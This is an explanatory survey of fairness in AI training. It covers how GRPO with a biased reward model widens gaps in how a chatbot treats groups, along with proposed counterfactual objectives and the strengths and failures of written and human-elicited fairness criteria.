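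The last two rows show the part that does affect GRPO. Switching from the female to the male prompt raised the reward by 0.379 for responses written for the male prompt, but by only 0.088 for responses written for the female prompt. A constant would raise both equally, so it can't explain the difference of 0.291. The corresponding difference for race is 0.178. Demir and colleagues halve these differences and describe the result as a bonus that each response earns under the prompt it was written for, about 0.15 for gender and 0.09 for race. They tested only one reward model and give no confidence intervals for these numbers.

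### Why GRPO's normalization doesn't remove the bias

Suppose a man and a woman each ask a chatbot how to choose a mortgage. One possible answer compares fixed and variable rates evenly, and another recommends the fixed rate as the safer choice. The reward model gives them these scores:

| | Even comparison | Cautious advice |
|---|---|---|
| Man's prompt | 3 | 1 |
| Woman's prompt | 1 | 3 |

If the policy writes each answer twice for each prompt, the rewards for each prompt have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. GRPO then gives the even comparison an advantage of +1 for the man and −1 for the woman, and gives the cautious advice −1 for the man and +1 for the woman. After enough training, the policy gives men the even comparison and women the cautious advice.

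Adding 5 to every reward in the man's row would not change these advantages, because normalization removes any constant added to a row. But it preserves the order of the responses within each row, and here that order depends on gender. It also treats each row separately, so the training signal does not reflect that the answers have diverged.

### Four objectives that link the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tested four ways to connect the prompts, which they call x and x′. Three of them use rewards, and the remaining one, response matching, compares the policy's word choices directly. For the same unfinished response, it penalizes differences between the policy's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, q and q′:

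loss = GRPO loss + λ · average over tokens of JS(q, q′)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and at most 0.69. Averaging over tokens makes the penalty weak against short differences. If the probabilities are completely different at one token in a 200-token response and identical at all the others, the average is only 0.0035, and the penalty is 0.00035 with λ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments. Response matching can also penalize harmless differences, such as "he" in one response and "she" in the other.

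Reward symmetrization scores each response under both prompts and takes the average:

reward = ½ · [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

The function τ swaps demographic words, so "She can call her doctor" becomes "He can call his doctor". In the mortgage example, both answers then receive a reward of 2 under either prompt, and training no longer increases the difference between the groups.

Demir and colleagues object that averaging doesn't penalize unequal scores. A response that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats one that scores 5 under both. The groups can still be treated equally, though, because swapping the words twice restores the original text, so a response and its swapped version always earn the same average. The response with scores of 10 and 2 would therefore win for both groups. If a policy starts out treating the groups alike, these rewards don't systematically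 push it to stop, although chance differences between samples can still grow.

Reward expectation matching adds a penalty when the average rewards differ between the two prompts:

penalty = ½ · (μ − μ′)²

Here μ is the average reward of the responses to x, scored under x, and μ′ is the corresponding average for x′. The penalty raises the reward of the lower-scoring group but also lowers that of the higher-scoring group, so it can make answers worse for one group. It also relies on comparing rewards across prompts.

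The transformed version avoids that comparison by scoring both groups' responses under the same prompt:

penalty = ½ · (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ · (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Under the man's prompt, it compares responses written for men with those written for women, after swapping the words. It then does the same under the woman's prompt. Any constant attached to a prompt cancels out.

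The table applies both penalties to the mortgage example:

| Outcome | Expectation matching | Transformed version |
|---|---|---|
| Men get the even comparison, women get the cautious advice | 0 | 4 |
| Everyone gets the even comparison | 2 | 0 |
| Everyone gets the even comparison, and all scores under the man's prompt are 5 higher | 24.5 | 0 |

Plain expectation matching gets every row wrong. It accepts the policy that treats men and women differently, because each group's answer scores 3 under its own prompt, and penalizes the policies that treat them alike. The transformed version judges all three rows correctly.

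To use the transformed penalty in GRPO, Demir and colleagues convert it into a correction to each response's reward:

reward = GRPO reward − α · g · (r − r̄) + α · g′ · (r^τ − r̄^τ)

The gaps g and g′ are the two differences inside the squared terms of the penalty. The response scores r under its own prompt and r^τ under the other prompt after the swap, and r̄ and r̄^τ are the average scores of the other responses in its group. Leaving a response out of its own average keeps it from biasing the estimate of the gap.

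The correction can be too weak to stop the groups from diverging. If 75% of men and 25% of women currently get the even comparison, both gaps are 1. With α = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the reward for giving a man the even comparison falls from 0.58 to 0.48, and the reward for giving him the cautious advice rises from −1.73 to −1.43. The policy still learns to give men the even comparison, but more slowly. A larger α or a wider spread of raw scores would strengthen the correction.

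### What training did to quality and bias

The full dataset contains 2,582 prompt pairs from four public sources. A language model labelled the pairs using a policy written with domain experts. It marked 1,737 as "invariant", meaning that both people should get the same help, 379 as "dependent", meaning that correct answers have to differ, and 466 as "agnostic", meaning that either approach is reasonable.

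Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts that mention no people, so that the policy would begin with as little demographic bias as possible. They then trained it on only invariant pairs for 1,000 steps, using either ordinary GRPO or one of the four objectives, and tested each resulting policy on held-out pairs.

Three language models judged the responses on four points: whether the advice would be the same for the other group, whether it assumed the same level of ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether it made unrequested comments about race or gender. Two benchmarks added fixed-choice questions. DiscrimEval measures how much a person's race or gender changes a model's yes-or-no decisions, for example about a loan, and Difference Awareness includes questions that call for equal treatment.

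Ordinary GRPO raised the reward on held-out prompts that mention no one's race or gender, which suggests that general quality improved. But it lowered the judges' scores on all four points and ended with the largest DiscrimEval gap and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Before training, responses written for the group in a prompt scored almost the same as responses swapped in from the other group. After ordinary GRPO, the responses written for the prompt's own group scored clearly higher.

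All four objectives reached a similar reward to ordinary GRPO, so by this measure linking the prompts reduced general quality little. The transformed version had the best judge scores. When users asked how to help a grandmother find a Medicare plan, the policy trained with ordinary GRPO told the user with a black grandmother that she needed "culturally competent, patient-centered support", but made no such comment to the user with a white grandmother. The policy trained with the transformed version gave the two users much more similar answers.

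The other objectives failed in different ways. Response matching did well on the fixed-choice benchmarks, but its written answers started alike and then diverged, often through short demographic remarks. In one pair, next-token probabilities differed by 0.007 on average, but the finished responses differed by 0.26. Reward symmetrization reduced stereotypes but added whole paragraphs of commentary. When asked about mortgages, the policy told a woman, but not a man, that women often prefer fixed rates and that these are a safer choice for them. Plain expectation matching produced changes in substance, as well as remarks about identity or diversity for only one group.

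As the mortgage calculation suggests for this value of α, the objectives slowed the growth of bias, but none returned the policy to its original level of invariance. Doubling α to 0.2 narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further but reduced the reward, the judge scores and the accuracy on equal-treatment questions.

Testing on BBQ would not have revealed any of this, because on the items that matched the training groups, even the policy trained with ordinary GRPO was more accurate than the starting model on disambiguated questions and less biased on ambiguous ones.

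The judge scores are informative but imprecise. Each judge saw only one response and had to imagine the answer to the other prompt. An unrequested comment therefore lowered the score even if both groups received it, and judges could miss differences that only a side-by-side comparison would show. The judges' agreement on invariant pairs, corrected for chance, was only 0.26, although averaging over many responses removes some of the noise. Demir and colleagues also used the judge scores to choose α, which may make the transformed version look slightly better than it is.

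Reinforcement learning doesn't always amplify bias. It reduced bias in the ChatGPT models that Eloundou and colleagues tested, though they studied names rather than explicit statements of gender, and commercial models whose training involves far more than a single reward model. Demir and colleagues started from an unusually neutral model, which left more room for bias to grow. They also set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.001, which did little to keep the policy close to its starting point. Their experiment is good evidence that a biased reward model can create gaps between groups, but it doesn't show how large those gaps are in deployed chatbots.

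### Prompts where race or gender matters

Some prompts, such as a request for notable female filmmakers, should not get the same answer when the race or gender they mention changes. Demir and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that mixed invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts that mention no one's race or gender. They applied reward symmetrization or the transformed version only to the invariant pairs and trained on the ordinary reward for the other prompts.

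The judges scored dependent pairs on appropriate tone, good judgement and real use of the demographic information. These scores fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed near the starting level with either objective. Policies trained with either objective used relevant information about as much as the policy trained with ordinary GRPO. Agnostic pairs also scored better with either objective than with ordinary GRPO, whether the judges applied the invariant or the dependent criteria.

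The benchmark results were less favourable. The transformed version preserved accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment, but it was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on questions that call for treating groups differently. The DiscrimEval gap grew by the same amount under all three methods. Some of the gain in invariance therefore seems to come from making the policy less likely to distinguish between groups at all, and the rest doesn't carry over to yes-or-no decisions.

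The result also depends on the labels. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable when a person's race or gender should affect an answer, so they plan to release the prompt pairs but not the judging criteria.

### Do equal rewards mean equal treatment?

If two groups receive the same answers apart from the swapped words, the transformed penalty is zero. But a zero penalty doesn't mean the answers are the same, because the penalty measures only differences in average score. Suppose the reward model scores advice to become a nurse the same as advice to become a doctor, whoever the advice is for. A policy that suggests nursing for every daughter and medicine for every son then has a penalty of zero. Two groups can also have the same average score but different risks of getting a low-scoring answer. For example, men might always get an answer that scores 3, while half the women get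 one that scores 1 and half get one that scores 5.

The penalty can also err in the opposite direction, because τ swaps every demographic word on its list, including words about people other than the user. Suppose a man and a woman both ask for a story about an engineer and get the same story about a male engineer. τ changes the engineer to a woman, and if the reward model scores stories about female engineers lower, the penalty registers a gap even though the two users were treated identically. Demir and colleagues mention this limitation and also note that τ doesn't change names, so it can't be used to compare answers for Mary and John.

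A biased reward model also keeps training the policy towards biased answers while the penalty counteracts it. In the mortgage example, the ordinary reward still favours different answers for men and women throughout training. Unequal average rewards are therefore a useful warning sign, but evidence of equal treatment has to come from measures that don't depend on the same reward model, such as side-by-side human comparisons of the two answers.

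Correcting the reward model would remove the bias before training passes it on. FARO adds constraints when the reward model is trained, and Kumar and colleagues change the reward model's training data. Demir and colleagues kept their reward model fixed and left it to future work to develop one that ignores irrelevant demographic cues. Their experiments don't show whether the four objectives would still be worth using with such a model.

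## How written criteria and human judgements of fairness hold up under test

A reward penalty can be zero while a policy treats two groups differently. Similarly, a classifier can exactly satisfy a standard written criterion, such as demographic parity or equal opportunity, and still mistreat a subgroup, lower one group's results without helping anyone, or gradually harm the group that the designer wanted to protect. People often cite these failures as a reason to learn fairness from human judgements instead, although people disagree about fairness and the same person's answers may change from one week to the next.

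Most of the evidence on both sides comes from classifiers and surveys. Little of it comes from reward models.

### Parity for each attribute but not for their combinations

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population split evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. The classifier satisfies parity exactly for both attributes because it accepts half of each racial group and half of each gender, even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

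FARO's version of parity, which compares how well a reward model reproduces annotators' choices, can fail in the same way. Suppose the average preference probabilities are:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| White | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The gap is zero by race and zero by gender, but 0.30 between black men and black women. A designer can prevent this by listing the combinations as separate groups, as FARO allows. But ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain few people.

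Kearns and colleagues point out that nobody can demand parity for every conceivable subgroup. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group consisting of the people it misclassified. They therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule on the sensitive attributes can define, and weight each violation by the subgroup's size:

unfairness = (subgroup's share of the population) · |subgroup's rate − overall rate|

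Weighting by subgroup size means an auditor doesn't need precise estimates for tiny subgroups, but it also gives those subgroups little protection. If the overall acceptance rate is 50%, a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population and is never accepted has an unfairness of 0.005. A subgroup that makes up 20% of the population and has an acceptance rate of 40% has an unfairness of 0.02. A tolerance of 0.01 permits the first case and rules out the second.

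Kearns and colleagues prove that checking a classifier for fairness across many subgroups is computationally hard in the worst case. In practice, ordinary learning methods can often do it. Their training procedure alternates between an algorithm that looks for the subgroup with the largest fairness violation and one that retrains the classifier with a penalty for the violations found so far.

The test used data on 1,994 US communities to predict which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The subgroups were defined by 18 attributes, mostly about race. The error rate was about 12% when the worst subgroup's unfairness in false positives was 0.025, and about 21% when it was zero. Always predicting low crime would give an error rate of 30%. These results are from the training data, and zero unfairness means only that the search found no violation.

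The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common fairness methods often met their constraints for single attributes but violated them for combinations of attributes. Metric elicitation has the same weakness because it also relies on a fixed list of groups, whereas judgements about pairs of individuals don't rely on one.

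### Equality by making one group worse off

Suppose a screening tool finds 90 of 100 cancers in group 1 and 70 of 100 in group 2. A developer requires equal true-positive rates and otherwise maximizes accuracy. There are two simple ways to comply:

| Change | Cancers found | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise group 2 to 90 | 20 more | 60 more | 40 more |
| Lower group 1 to 70 | 20 fewer | 10 fewer | 10 more |

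Lowering group 1 costs less accuracy, so the algorithm chooses it. Twenty more people have an undetected cancer, and nobody in group 2 benefits.

Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures make it likely, because they define fairness as narrowing the gap between groups with the least loss of accuracy. It proposes setting a minimum rate for every group instead. With a minimum of 80%, the tool would have to find ten more cancers in group 2 and could leave group 1 at 90%. A gap of ten points would remain, and the designer would have to justify choosing 80%.

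A defender of strict parity can reply that a hospital owes its patients equal treatment even when equality benefits no one. This is a respectable view of how institutions should behave, but it is hard to accept when it leads to missed cancers.

In a reward model, what gets levelled down may be accuracy about people's preferences. Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, adapt measures of income inequality to compare how well a model predicts each annotator's choices. One is the Gini coefficient:

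G = Σ |Eᵤ − Eᵥ| / (2 · n² · average error)

Eᵤ is the error rate for annotator u, n is the number of annotators, and the sum covers all ordered pairs. The table applies it to three models, each with four annotators:

| Error rates (%) | Average error | Highest error | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 50 | 20% | 50% | 0.375 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2% | 5% | 0.375 |

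A reward model that tosses a coin is perfectly fair by the Gini coefficient, while the third model, which correctly predicts everyone's choices at least 95% of the time, looks as unfair as the model in the first row. Gowaikar and colleagues also report the average and highest error, which show that the third model is best. A designer who optimized only the Gini coefficient would reward levelling down.

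Their Atkinson index gives extra weight to the people the model serves best. Economists designed it to emphasize the lowest incomes, but here the lowest values are the smallest errors. At its most extreme setting, the index is 1 − (lowest error / average error), so it singles out the best-served annotator instead of the worst-served one.

### Harm that appears later

Parity can also harm the people it is supposed to help after the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a bank that lends according to credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. The change in a group's average score is

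Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x), where Δ(x) = c₊ · ρ(x) + c₋ · (1 − ρ(x))

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends at that score, and ρ(x) is the chance of repayment. Repaying changes the score by c₊ and defaulting changes it by c₋, which is negative.

Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Group A has 100 people and group B has 500.

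| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Expected score change per loan | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 70% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20% | 20% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | −60 | −2.0 |

If the bank maximizes profit under each of three rules, the results are:

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Average score change, A | Average score change, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
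| No constraint | 20% | 70% | +10.5 | +36.8 |
| Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | −6.0 | +36.8 |
| Equal opportunity | 40% | 51% | +12.0 | +27.0 |

Under parity, the bank lends to 30 people in A who will probably default rather than give up good loans in B, and A's average score falls. Equal opportunity is better for A here because it equalizes lending only among people who would repay, but it also denies loans to some reliable borrowers in B.

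Liu and colleagues prove that, depending on the numbers, either criterion can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Without a fairness constraint, the average score can't fall as long as every loan that is profitable for the bank also helps the borrower on average. Parity looks better when the bank underestimates how likely group A is to repay, since some of the extra loans are then good ones. Their model covers a single round of lending and assumes that rejection leaves an applicant's score unchanged, which may understate its harm.

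One response is to target the later outcome directly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a classifier with an unfair long-term effect below a limit the user sets. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate delayed impact from what happened after earlier decisions and use the estimate as a reward. For a chatbot that gives career advice, this would require data on what users did with the advice. Annotators who compare two answers can't supply that data, so a reward learned from their choices misses later effects, as a written criterion does.

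### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

A fair answer sometimes depends on which group the question mentions. US law, for example, lets a synagogue prefer Jewish candidates for some posts, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks assume a fair language model gives the same answer whichever group is mentioned.

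The benchmark has eight parts with 2,000 questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four parts are descriptive, with answers based on facts such as laws or employment statistics. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on value judgements, such as which of two stereotyped assumptions is more harmful.

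Wang and colleagues use two scores. Let a be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks one group, and b the number on which it picks a group although it should treat both alike. Then

difference awareness = a / (all questions where the groups differ)

contextual awareness = a / (a + b)

A model that picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 cases where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 cases where it should treat them alike, scores 0.60 on the first measure and 0.75 on the second. Random guessing scores one third on both. The second score doesn't count wrong picks in cases where the groups differ. A model could pick the wrong group in half of those cases and still score 1, as long as it never picks a group when it should treat them alike.

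Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on BBQ and on DiscrimEval, the benchmark of yes-or-no decisions, but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its difference awareness, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that they were not. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

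The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The finding that a model can score well on BBQ while ignoring differences that matter is more likely to still hold. It also limits written rules for counterfactual prompt pairs, which must apply only where the group is irrelevant.

Demir and colleagues labelled their prompt pairs under a policy that treats positively worded requests as invariant by default. A "dependent" label requires citing the specific content that should differ, and unclear cases are labelled "agnostic". These defaults settle many cases before training starts.

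People also dispute the expected answers to the benchmark's normative questions. One question is whether more effort should go into increasing the representation of black or white Americans among management analysts, and the expected answer is black Americans. A person who opposes affirmative action would disagree. Wang and colleagues therefore advise users to choose the parts of the benchmark whose values they accept, and generally not to average the eight scores.

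### Which criterion matches people's judgements

*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause, 2019) tested which written criterion best matches people's judgements of fairness. Participants compared algorithms that predicted either crime or skin cancer risk. The experiment chose each question to narrow down which criterion best explained the participant's earlier answers. Demographic parity matched people's choices best in both settings, even after the researchers had explained the alternatives.

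This is awkward for both approaches. Hardt and colleagues criticized parity for ruling out perfectly accurate decisions, and it harms group A in the lending example. Metric elicitation can't represent parity with error rates alone, so its weights would misdescribe the views of many of these participants.

In 2020, Galen Harrison and colleagues found support for a different criterion when they asked 502 crowdworkers to compare models for bail decisions. Respondents generally preferred equal false-positive rates to equal accuracy, but on every trade-off tested, a sizeable minority strongly preferred the other side. The two studies offered people different choices, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they make it hard to speak of a single public view of fairness.

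Jung and colleagues trained classifiers on students' judgements about pairs of defendants, then checked whether enforcing those judgements more strictly also narrowed gaps in false-positive rates between racial groups. The gap between black and white defendants narrowed, but gaps between other pairs of groups narrowed much less. The researchers interpreted this as partial agreement between the students' views and the standard criterion of equal false-positive rates.

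The gap in false-positive rates could shrink even if the students didn't care about false positives, because strict enforcement pushed some classifiers towards random guessing. A classifier that gives every defendant the same chance of a high-risk label has no such gap. Comparing the results with those from the same number of randomly chosen constraints would help to separate the two explanations.

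The students' judgements were also not simply in conflict with the facts. A classifier's error correlated more strongly with the total number of constraints (0.69) than with the number of pairs in which a student wanted equal predictions for two defendants of whom only one reoffended (0.49), even though such pairs would be expected to reduce accuracy most.

A study by Hanchen Wang and colleagues, also from 2019, suggests that judgements of this kind have some regularity. They collected people's judgements on the COMPAS data and used them to learn measures of how similar two defendants are. These measures fitted the judgements better than ordinary geometric distance between the defendants' records. Geometric distance is a weak baseline, though, because it gives no special weight to the features that people consider relevant.

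### Whether people give the same answer twice

To learn fairness from people, researchers usually ask them each question once. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, a 2024 paper by Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, tests whether people give the same answer when asked again. In ten sessions over two weeks, participants answered the same questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average. Changes were more common when people found the decision difficult or took longer over it.

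The kidney allocation result matters for any method that relies on single answers, although kidney allocation isn't the same as fairness between groups. Metric elicitation is especially exposed because one mistake can send its search in the wrong direction, though not every mistake does harm. If a person makes mistakes on 10% of questions, the chance of at least one in a 28-question search is 95%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the error rate to 2.8% if the mistakes are independent, but the chance of at least one wrong majority answer in the search would still be 55%.

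Ordinary reward models cope better with inconsistent answers, but inconsistency also makes it harder to measure whether a reward model serves everyone equally. Suppose one annotator gives their usual answer 95% of the time and another does so 85% of the time. Even a reward model that always predicted both people's usual answers would have error rates of 5% and 15%. The Gini coefficient of those error rates would be 0.25, even though the model had captured both people's usual answers equally well. Repeating some questions would show how much of a gap in error rates comes from the annotators' own inconsistency.

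These checks are impossible on many datasets because they don't record which annotator made which choice. Gowaikar and colleagues list several widely used preference datasets with this problem, including HH-RLHF and Safe RLHF. They had to test instead on 22 people's comparisons of Montreal street views and on ratings of jokes, and found that accuracy varied between users on both.

### Direct comparisons of written and human-informed rules

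The closest thing to a direct comparison concerns toxicity classifiers for online comments. A common written rule requires the classifier to give a comment the same label after a program swaps one group's name for another's. The rule fails when the swap changes the comment's meaning. For example, replacing "gay" with "straight" in "that's so gay" removes the insult, so the label should change. Swapping words also misses the many other ways a text can refer to a group.

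In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Florian Dorner and colleagues used GPT-3 and a style-transfer model to generate a wider range of rewritten comments. Crowdworkers judged whether each comment and its rewrite deserved the same treatment, and agreed that many pairs did. Dorner and colleagues also trained a model on a limited number of these judgements to predict which other pairs people would accept, and used its predictions to train fairer classifiers.

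In this study, the written rule was still that equivalent comments should get the same label, and crowdworkers decided which comments were equivalent. That seems sensible, because people are better at recognizing an exception than at stating a general rule. But the rule then depends on who the crowdworkers are, and a majority of them may not notice an insult that is obvious to the group it targets.

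Jung and colleagues propose another combination, in which their algorithm enforces both people's judgements about individuals and a standard criterion such as equal false-positive rates. Their behavioural study didn't test this combination.

Few studies directly compare written fairness criteria with human judgements, and part of the difficulty is choosing a measure. Scoring each method by its agreement with people's judgements favours the method trained on those judgements, while scoring by the parity gap favours the parity constraint. A fairer test would train the same reward model both ways and have people affected by the results judge them without knowing which method produced which. No published study appears to have done this.

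The table compares the main approaches on practical grounds.

| Approach | Data needed | Transparency | Stability | Transfer to new settings | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written constraint | Group labels, and true outcomes for error-rate criteria | High | The formula is fixed, but its effects change with the population | Easy to reuse, but may cause harm where conditions differ | The designer |
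| Written welfare function | A separate reward for each group | High for the formula, low for the rewards | Sensitive to the scale of each group's rewards | The formula transfers, but the rewards need new data | The designer, using annotators' preferences |
| Metric elicitation | From dozens to many thousands of comparisons per person | High, because the weights are readable | One early slip can mislead the search | Possible if the groups and types of error stay the same | The people questioned, within the designer's formula |
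| Judgements about pairs of people | About 50 judgements per person in the one study, plus true outcomes | Low, because no general formula results | Varies widely between people | Guaranteed only for the same population, with very large samples | Stakeholders, within the designer's tolerances |
| Past decisions | Complete records with true outcomes | Moderate, because different weights can explain one record | Depends on how consistent the decisions were | Some success, with algorithms as the experts | Past decision-makers |
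| Votes | Thousands of games, with votes | Low for a learned rule, unless a simpler one imitates it | Two studies by one research group reached similar rules | Untested outside the investment game | The majority of participants |
| Scorer trained on AI labels | Thousands of labels, which are cheap | Low | Fixed after training, but agreement with people is weak | Narrowed gaps on three new tasks | The authors of the instructions and the developers of the labelling model |
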